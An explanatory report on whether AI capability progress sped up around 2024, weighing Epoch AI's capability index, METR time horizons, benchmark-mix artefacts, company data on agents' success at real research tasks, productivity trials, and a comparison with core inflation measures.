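Epoch AI first found the acceleration in data up to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set an ECI record since December 2021, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the two slopes give 85%. The same method put the bend in METR's horizons in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.

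The difference in the size of the speedup may be due to chance, since the ECI's 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The dates agree less well, because the interval for the ECI's bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That excludes METR's date of October 2024, though METR's date is uncertain too.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two statistics that penalise extra complexity. The stricter statistic favoured two lines by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one about 80% of the time on that statistic and 90% on the other. This is moderate evidence that the index's trend changed, but Epoch AI had not yet compared the two lines with a smooth curve.

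An April 2024 date also fits poorly with the usual explanation, reasoning models, because the first of them came out that September. The method may have caused the mismatch, since a sudden jump in September can look like an earlier bend if the two trend lines have to meet. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and did not require them to meet. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other when the first reasoning models appeared. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

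### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the finding more thoroughly. It covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, the current version of the machine learning benchmark.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which would mean no acceleration. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line with at most one bend. The other five were smooth curves that steepen, from one barely faster than a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

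A flexible curve can fit old data well by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on models from the next six months. It then added one more release and repeated this until it ran out of data. It chose the six-month period in advance and also checked shorter and longer ones.

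On three of the four measures, curves that steepened predicted better than a single straight line. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast from then on. Several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

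This is good evidence that scores did start rising faster, but it doesn't show whether the models or the tests caused the change. If newer tests exaggerate every improvement, and keep doing so, a curve that steepens will predict next year's scores better than one that doesn't, even if AI is improving at the same pace as before.

A single straight line predicted scores best on only one measure, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Companies have not focused on such conditions in recent reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. Epoch AI also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a bend in the trend.

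The three measures that show an acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately tried to improve their models at them. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How a change of tests can look like acceleration

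Lewis offers a rival explanation. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and on average they separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If an index doesn't fully adjust for this, AI progress will seem to speed up as the index shifts to the new tests.

In this invented example, capability rises by one unit every year. The old exam has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1, and the new exam has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3. An analyst wrongly assumes that both have a slope of 1 and links the exams using the year 2 model, which took both.

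| Year | True capability | Old exam | New exam | Capability the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | not taken | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | not taken | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 12% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | not taken | 50% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | not taken | 88% | 6 |

The analyst sees progress double in year 2, although only the exam has changed. If a second model had taken both exams, the analyst could have worked out the right slope, and the false acceleration would have disappeared.

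The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so sharper tests would make progress falsely appear to speed up only if the index underestimated their slopes. It may do so, because the fit includes a penalty that makes extreme slopes less extreme, and without the penalty Lewis finds that new benchmarks discriminate about twice as sharply as old ones. If the true ratio of new slopes to old is 2 and the index uses 1.5, progress on the new tests will seem a third faster than it is. By this rough calculation, the ECI's 85% acceleration would shrink to about 40%.

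The new benchmarks also test different skills, and even perfect slope estimates can't correct for that. Suppose factual knowledge always improves by one unit a year and reasoning by two. If an index consists mostly of knowledge tests before 2024 and mostly of reasoning tests afterwards, it will rise faster after 2024 even though neither skill has sped up. Benchmarks did shift in this direction, towards maths, coding and multi-step problems.

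METR's tasks changed in a similar way as models improved. The suite combines one-step tasks of 30 seconds or less with a larger set of longer tasks. Weak models are measured mainly on the short tasks and strong models on the long ones. Lewis argues that long tasks separate models more sharply because one failed step can ruin the whole task. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Part of the difference between these gains comes from the S-shaped curve that relates log-odds to success rates, but the gain on the ten-step task is still about a third larger when measured in log-odds.

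METR's method can't correct for this because it fits a single slope to each model across all tasks. *How to game the METR plot* gives another reason to worry about the mix of tasks. It recovers METR's exponential trend without knowing which tasks each model solved, using only the overall share of tasks solved, the distribution of task lengths and an assumed constant slope. It also notes that success falls steadily with the logarithm of task length only among the short tasks.

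Lewis thinks the ECI and METR's horizons may both have started rising faster because reasoning models were then scored on tests that suited them or distinguished more sharply between them, but calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

### What the two explanations predict

The two explanations can be compared on three further sets of results.

| Test | If AI progress sped up in 2024 | If the measures share an artefact |
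|---|---|---|
| WeirdML V2 | A bend, unless the speed-up missed this kind of task | No bend |
| METR's longer tasks alone | A bend in 2024 | A steeper line with no bend |
| METR's newer task suite | A bend of similar size | A bend that depends on the mix of tasks |

WeirdML V2 uses the same 17 tasks throughout, so it has no point where newer tests replace older ones. Its trend is a straight line, as Lewis's argument predicts, but that also fits Epoch AI's view that the speed-up came from training models to work under other conditions. *WeirdML* limits each program to two minutes on a single graphics chip, and leaves out most models from before mid-2023 because they could not take in enough text to attempt the tasks. The result is evidence against a speed-up in every skill, but does little to help choose between the two explanations. A better test would run the same models on the same tasks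 with tools and unlimited attempts. If the speed-up came from training models to work that way, the line should bend.

The evidence from METR's longer tasks is just as ambiguous. METR's original paper found a steeper trend on them than on the whole suite, which Lewis takes as evidence that the apparent speed-up is an artefact. But GPT-3 solved none of the longer tasks, and METR assigned GPT-2 a score of zero without running it. The steeper trend therefore depends mainly on later models, and a real speed-up in 2024 would also make it steeper. A useful test would look for a bend in the trend within the longer tasks, using only models that can solve some of them.

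The short tasks do distort individual horizons. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. The added passes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. This shows that one curve doesn't describe both short and longer tasks well, but it doesn't show that the poor fit produced the 2024 bend.

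METR's newer task suite gives some evidence that progress really sped up. The trend since 2024 was 52% faster than the trend since 2023 on the original suite and 48% faster on the newer one. The acceleration was therefore similar, although both trends were steeper on the newer suite. However, the two periods overlap and the suites share most of their tasks, including the short ones, so an artefact could easily appear in both results.

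Estimates for individual models changed much more. On METR's original tasks, the horizon grew by about two-thirds of a doubling between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. On the newer tasks it hardly grew, which makes 2023 look flatter and the later rise look more sudden. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and thinks the newer ones probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

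In METR's case, the timing of the bend is evidence against the artefact. Even on the newer tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon seven times as long as the longest of the short tasks. If moving to the longer tasks had caused the bend, the bend should have appeared around GPT-4 rather than in October 2024. Lewis could reply that short tasks still provided most of GPT-4's successes, and so still shaped its curve.

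Comparing models released at about the same time provides stronger evidence of a real change. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, came out within a week of each other in December 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o1 scores 142.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 135.2, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The gap equals more than a year of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. A stretched scale could exaggerate the gap but not create it, because the index puts both models on the same scale.

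Reasoning models were therefore probably a real advance on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The size of the later speed-up is less certain, because the estimate compares rates of progress from periods with different tests. The tests also still favour maths and coding, so the December comparison can't show that legal drafting or management advice improved as much.

### A real but temporary speed-up

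Progress could also have sped up for a reason that cannot last. The commenter Matheus Popst argues that companies were expanding methods that are expensive to scale, but from a very low starting point. Popst cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that, by October 2025, companies had expanded reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold expansion would multiply the total cost by about a million.

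If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can use ten times as much of it and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes up half the budget, using ten times as much makes total spending 5.5 times as large. Progress that depends on expanding reinforcement learning in this way should therefore slow once it becomes a major expense.

METR suggested something similar in its original paper: training models to act as agents might have given a one-off boost in 2024 and 2025. But METR thought such training was more likely to raise the long-run growth rate. Popst addressed the comment to a group of forecasters who had published a model of AI timelines. One of them replied that their uncertainty about the current doubling time allowed for a temporary speed-up. That forecaster's own central estimate of the doubling time was 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend.

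Even a temporary speed-up would have lasting effects. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend. They would remain 11 times as long even if the old pace then returned. An official who expects a slowdown should still plan for the longer horizons.

The 2026 data do not show a slowdown so far. In Epoch AI's September figures, the ECI record rose at 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from December until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released between June and mid-August beat Fable 5's score. By late August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend line, so an analyst might well have concluded at that point that the boost was over.

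The autumn releases reversed the impression of a slowdown. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before they came out, predicted about 168 points for mid-November, with a 90% interval from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. The two figures are not perfectly comparable because of refits, but a slowdown would have put the score below the trend.

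The 50% horizons are less helpful, because the longest had passed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. The 80% horizons were still well below this limit in spring 2026. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks in August 2025, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of 186 minutes by May 2026. The newer tasks lengthened GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If they lengthened its 80% horizon by as much, the 80% horizon doubled 2.3 times in nine months, or about once every four months. This is a rough estimate from two models, but it does not suggest a return to the old seven-month doubling time.

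These results are evidence against a slowdown beginning in early 2026, but not against one beginning in 2027. A new cause of faster progress could also hide the end of the old one, and METR has reported an acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 that it attributes largely to AI helping with research. Popst argues that AI assistance cannot explain the original acceleration, since the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. If both are right, the ECI might show what looks like one long acceleration even though its cause had changed.

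### When a second measure adds evidence

Two measures that agree count as two separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that progress sped up. A measure has an 80% chance of showing a bend if progress did speed up, and a 20% chance if it did not. Seeing a bend multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the official's estimate from 50% to 80%.

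If a second measure has the same accuracy and its errors are independent, a bend in it also multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability from 80% to 94%. But if the two measures share a flaw, the second might have a 60% chance of showing a false bend whenever the first does. The second bend then multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, and the probability rises to 84%. If the two measures always err together, the second adds no evidence, even if it is very precise.

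Epoch AI's three accelerating measures are not independent. The maths index and the ECI agree partly because they share benchmarks. METR's time horizons provide better corroboration because they are based on METR's own tasks and human completion times. But both METR's suite and the ECI test newer models on harder tasks that require more reasoning, and both favour skills that companies were training at the time.

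The two measures support each other reasonably well as evidence that AI progress sped up in programming, since their shared focus on programming suits that claim. They are weaker evidence that AI progress sped up in general, because both leave out much the same kinds of work. An official planning for law or social care would learn more from a single test of that work, begun before 2024 and kept unchanged since, than from another index of maths and code.

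## Benchmark progress compared with performance on real work

Benchmarks leave out most ordinary work, so officials need another way to check whether rising scores carry over to it. AI companies have begun to provide one by estimating how often AI agents finish the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them every day. Figures published in autumn 2026 suggest that the tasks agents complete reliably are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. It is harder to tell whether agents are also improving more slowly at real work.

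### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish, without human intervention, the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks the results down by how long each task would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
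|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, rightly stresses this contrast over the 46% average, which would badly mislead a manager who needs serving code.

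*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. The writer Ramez Naam has compared data from Google and OpenAI with benchmark trends at an 80% success rate. Naam puts one benchmark-based horizon, 26.7 hours, at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

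### How OpenAI estimates success and human time

OpenAI explained its approach in an earlier *Research acceleration* report in September. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and a task's difficulty is the estimated time a human would take. OpenAI does not time people doing the tasks, whereas METR does for most of its shorter ones. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports may not be comparable.

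The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly distort its success rate. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The success rate across all 100 could then be anywhere from about 32%, if every unclear task failed, to about 62%, if every one succeeded.

The result also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would rise to more than 70% when tasks completed with help are included. A research manager whose staff are available anyway may care more about the higher rate, while a regulator worried about agents working unsupervised needs the lower one.

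The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices of task could both explain the rise. For example, if 10% of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would succeed 30% of the time at OpenAI's rates for the two types of work. If monitoring grew to 40%, they would succeed 47% of the time without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did report a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August.

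Delegation can also make agents look worse, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of people using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for longer tasks, but not for vaguer or more difficult tasks that take a person just as long. The true improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the rise from 23% to 46%.

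A fixed set of real tasks would avoid this problem. Epoch AI tried something similar in October 2026, giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch AI. Repeating the tasks with later models would show a rate of improvement that doesn't depend on delegation, though 11 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

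### Naam's ratios of 33 and 41

Naam converts ECI scores into METR-style 80% horizons and compares them with the horizons from the companies' internal data. Based on the scores of the models each company's staff used, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam calculates that the horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates its own development, are 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

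The larger ratios, 133 and 177, come from a comparison with the best model available anywhere on 1 September. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, matching the models lowers the benchmark-based figure for OpenAI from 26.7 hours to about 6.6. Most of the difference between 33 and 133 therefore comes from the choice of model rather than from performance on real work.

The 26.7 hours also look high. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would put Claude Opus 4.6's at two to three hours. The ECI record at the start of September was about 163 points, 8 more than Opus 4.6's score. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, the best model would have an 80% horizon of six to nine hours. A stronger model or fewer points per doubling could make it longer, but the ratios of 33 and 41 are easier to reconcile with published measurements.

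Even 6.6 hours is an extrapolation, because it implies a 50% horizon of more than 26 hours, above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. But the gap in level is too large to attribute to the ECI, because it remains when no conversion is used. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, which comes from later models.

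Much of the gap could come from whose time is counted. METR counts a newcomer's hours, and in Kwa and colleagues' test on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's September description refers only to the time "a human would take", which could mean an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code. If so, a 12-minute task would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours, and the ratio would fall from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

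This correction is uncertain because the factor of 5 to 18 comes from a small set of tasks at another organisation. But it is large enough that the ratio is not a good measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities. Having both newcomers and OpenAI researchers do a sample of the delegated tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in units.

### The effect of the 80% threshold

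OpenAI's success rates are below 50% in both bands of task length, so an 80% horizon based on them depends on the shape of the curve at shorter lengths. Drawing the type of logistic curve that METR uses through the two bands, with tasks placed at the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives the following rough horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
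|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October result at the 80% threshold is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. If the matched models' 80% horizon is 6.6 hours, their 50% horizon should be roughly 26 to 40 hours, which is 12 to 18 times the internal figure of 2 hours 13 minutes. The gap is therefore about twice as large at the 80% threshold as at 50%.

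The two thresholds are further apart on real work because the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.46. Length matters less when agents fail for other reasons, such as missing background knowledge or an unclear request. An agent that often fails for those reasons may reach 80% success only on very short tasks, even if it sometimes completes a full day's work.

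Naam is right that 80% is closer than 50% to what an employer would call dependable. But the internal 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one. With the other band unchanged, the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes if agents had completed 45% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, and 21 minutes if they had completed 47%.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. The gap in hours widens even when both horizons double at the same pace, so real work is falling behind the benchmark trend only if the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-work horizon rises.

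On the rough horizons above, the answer depends on the threshold. The 50% horizon had a doubling time of five months, only a little longer than METR's figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023. Over seven months, that difference would have raised the ratio of the benchmark trend to the 50% horizon by about 18%, which is well within the likely error. The 80% horizon had a doubling time of 19 months, so the ratio of the benchmark trend to it would have more than doubled over the same period.

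The slow growth at 80% could be real, as agents may have learned to finish more long tasks while still failing on short ones for the same ordinary reasons. It could also be noise, since a change of one percentage point in March's shorter band would move that month's 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 16 minutes. Naam's comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts slightly less than one doubling, so errors of this size could easily hide a doubling or produce a false one.

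Success rates can also be compared without fitting a curve. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had succeeded on only 23% of tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete at around these success rates more than doubled in seven months. Unless changes in delegation explain the increase, it is at least as fast as METR's old doubling time of seven months. This is hard to reconcile with a stall in progress on real work, but progress towards dependable performance could still be slower.

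The evidence that agents perform worse on real work than on benchmarks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve more slowly on it. If performance on real work improved at the same rate as on benchmarks but from a level 33 times lower, it would be about five doublings behind, or roughly 22 months at METR's faster rate. If the level were 7 times lower, the lag would be about a year. An official who dismissed the benchmark trend because agents fail at so much real work today might see the abilities shown on benchmarks reach real work within a year or two.

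### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam addresses is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The ECI favours maths and coding and doesn't measure task length, which is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio. But METR's direct measurement of Mythos Preview gives a gap of about 15 without using the ECI.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. ECI scores for public models give little support for this. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score with GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, whereas a factor of 33 would correspond to a gap of about 25 points. Anthropic's lead also could not explain the matched ratios, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with those companies' own internal results. It could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best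 model from any company.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't in the code, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR's tasks have known solutions, but nobody checks beforehand that every task delegated in real work has one. If 20% of delegated tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80% of them. Any real agent would fall below 80% and so have no measurable 80% horizon, even if it were excellent at the tasks that could be done.

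If 15% of the tasks in both bands of the October figures were impossible, agents succeeded on 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the longer ones. The fitted 80% horizon would then rise from 16 minutes to 34, which halves the ratio between the benchmark-based horizon of 6.6 hours and this one. If 20% were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. The benchmark-based horizon would still be nine times as long, so impossible tasks alone probably don't explain the gap. Impossible tasks and the difference between newcomers' and insiders' hours could together account for nearly all of it.

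In METR's two collections with longer tasks, people also failed in about half of their attempts, even though the tasks had solutions. In a fair test of agents on delegated work, researchers would also attempt a random sample of the same tasks without AI. If the researchers succeeded on 75%, agents would have to outperform the people they assist to meet an 80% threshold.

OpenAI accepts that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The summary adds that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

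### Tasks that require judgement

Computers can check whether a program works, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Tasks that computers can check also suit reinforcement learning, so progress on them could be a poor guide to progress on work that computers can't check.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that test judgement relevant to AI research. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing interesting, so METR's researchers score the designs by judging whether they would use them. They considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

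Models are still weak at designing evaluations, but they are improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are ordinal, so they show that models improved but not how fast. They are also hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar for acceptable work without being one its staff would want.

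Scoring such tasks is slow and partly subjective. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff also criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are insiders' impressions, but they are consistent with METR's ratings, which also show that judgement is weak but improving.

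In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The gap exists, but there is weaker evidence that it is growing. Neither METR's ratings nor OpenAI's interviews provide a rate of progress that could be compared with a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of METR's longer tasks, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically. An official who needs a rate for open-ended work would do better to measure it than to use the rate for coding. The same experts could judge successive models on the same tasks without knowing which model did the work.

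### From completed tasks to productivity

An agent that completes a task doesn't necessarily save anyone time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, explaining and checking together take half an hour, and the researcher redoes the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, using the agent saves 6% of the researcher's time on average. At 46% it saves 29%, and at 80% it saves 63%. If explaining and checking take a full hour, the work takes 10% longer on average with an agent that succeeds 23% of the time.

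In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good reason not to estimate productivity by asking people how much faster they feel.

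METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with a larger group. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the results as part of an effort to assess how AI accelerates AI research. For developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

These estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures its effect only on the others. METR concluded that the data were weak evidence of the size of the speed-up and began to redesign the study. It thought developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

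Faster coding also doesn't necessarily lead to a proportional increase in finished software. In a 2026 study reported by MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Bottlenecks could explain the smaller rise in releases even if all the extra code were good. If coding takes up 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before, releases speed up by only 30%. Those other tasks then take up most of the time, so speeding up coding further would add little.

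Research has similar bottlenecks, but experts disagree about how much they slow progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain it observed, or about fortyfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputes this estimate and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace. This is one reason Redwood Research doubts that the gain is so large.

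Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. The figure therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, but it is further evidence that AI use in real research is growing fast.

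Improvement on clearly defined tasks at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast as its historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), an acceleration METR attributes largely to AI assistance. If METR is right about the cause, AI is already speeding up research despite its poor judgement, at least as measured by such tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic, which has some of the highest benchmark scores, has a smaller gap between benchmarks and real work.

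## Headline and core inflation as a model for AI measurement

A few fast-rising benchmarks can make it look as if all of AI has sped up. Economists have a similar problem with inflation, because a jump in the price of petrol can make it look as if all prices are rising faster. Headline inflation is the rise in the full price index. Core measures drop volatile components or give them less weight to show the underlying trend. AI analysts could filter benchmark gains in the same way, and the long history of core inflation gives some idea of when such filters help and when they fail.

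### Why central banks look past headline inflation

According to Money and Banking's *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?*, changes in interest rates take 12 to 18 months to affect inflation. If a central bank raised rates because a bad harvest had made food more expensive, the increase might slow the economy only after food prices had stopped rising. The Federal Reserve (2007), the US central bank, warned against making both inflation and employment more volatile in this way. A central bank therefore wants to know where inflation will settle over the next few years, and one month's headline figure is a poor guide to that.

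The distinction goes back to the oil and food shocks of the 1970s. *Alternative Responses of Policy to External Supply Shocks* (Gordon, 1975) described US inflation in 1973 and 1974 as a "hard-core" rate inherited from the 1960s plus four temporary "bubbles" caused by food shortages, the oil cartel's production cuts, the end of wage and price controls, and the falling dollar. Such events may raise prices permanently, but they raise the inflation rate only temporarily. Suppose prices normally rise by 4% a year and a jump in oil prices adds another 5% in one year. Inflation is about 9% that year and 4% the next, although prices stay about 5% higher than they would have been.

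### Three ways to filter prices

The simplest filter leaves out food and energy and rescales the weights of everything else. *Measurement and Theory of Core Inflation* (Almuzara and Sbordone, 2024) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had published a price index without food since 1957 and introduced one without food and energy in April 1977. Oil rose from less than $4 a barrel in 1973 to nearly $40 in 1980, so the reason for excluding energy was obvious. But Money and Banking's *Measuring Inflation Signal Extraction Redux* notes that researchers doubted from the beginning that any group of prices was always uninformative.

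The other two filters choose again each month what to leave out. For the weighted median, statisticians rank all spending categories by price change and take the one in the middle, with half of all spending on either side. For the trimmed mean, they discard a set share of spending at each end of the list and average the rest. If petrol is the outlier this month and air fares are next month, both methods adjust without anyone having to predict it.

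*Measuring Core Inflation* (Bryan and Cecchetti, 1994) gives an economic reason for excluding the largest and smallest price changes. In its model, every firm first raises its price in line with the general trend. Each firm then has a shock to its costs or sales, but changing a price again is expensive, so only firms with large shocks do it. Suppose the trend is 3%, and 10 firms out of 100 have shocks that make them raise prices by 13% instead. The average rise is 4%, but the median is still 3%. Equally large shocks that pushed other prices down would have cancelled these out in the average, so the average departs from the trend when the large shocks are mostly in one direction.

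Their data also showed that "food and energy" is a crude category. Given their weights, groceries and energy should have been the median item in about 15% of months between 1967 and 1992, but they were the median in only 7%. Restaurant meals, which are also food, were the median almost twice as often as their weight would suggest. An index that excludes restaurant meals along with groceries therefore loses one of the better indicators of the trend.

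### How quickly the filters find the trend

The Fed's inflation target uses the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which is broader than the consumer price index (CPI). Money and Banking tested three PCE measures by averaging each over the latest three months and comparing the result with the trend at that date. It defined the trend as average headline inflation over the surrounding three years.

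| Measure, averaged over three months | Typical miss, 1995–2024 |
|---|---|
| Headline | More than 1.5 points |
| Excluding food and energy | 0.76 points |
| Trimmed mean | 0.63 points |

A typical miss of 1.5 points makes the headline figure almost useless at this range when the target is 2%. Headline inflation tracks the trend well when averaged over 18 months, but partly because the two averages then share much of their data. At six months, the core measure and the trimmed mean are about equally accurate. Trimming therefore mostly saves a central bank time, because the bank can learn from one quarter of data what would otherwise take two or more.

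This test also has a limitation that matters for AI. Half of the three-year average comes from later data, so researchers can calculate the "true" trend only 18 months afterward. A filter can also score well over thirty mostly calm years and still fail in the year when the trend changes.

### The failure of 2021

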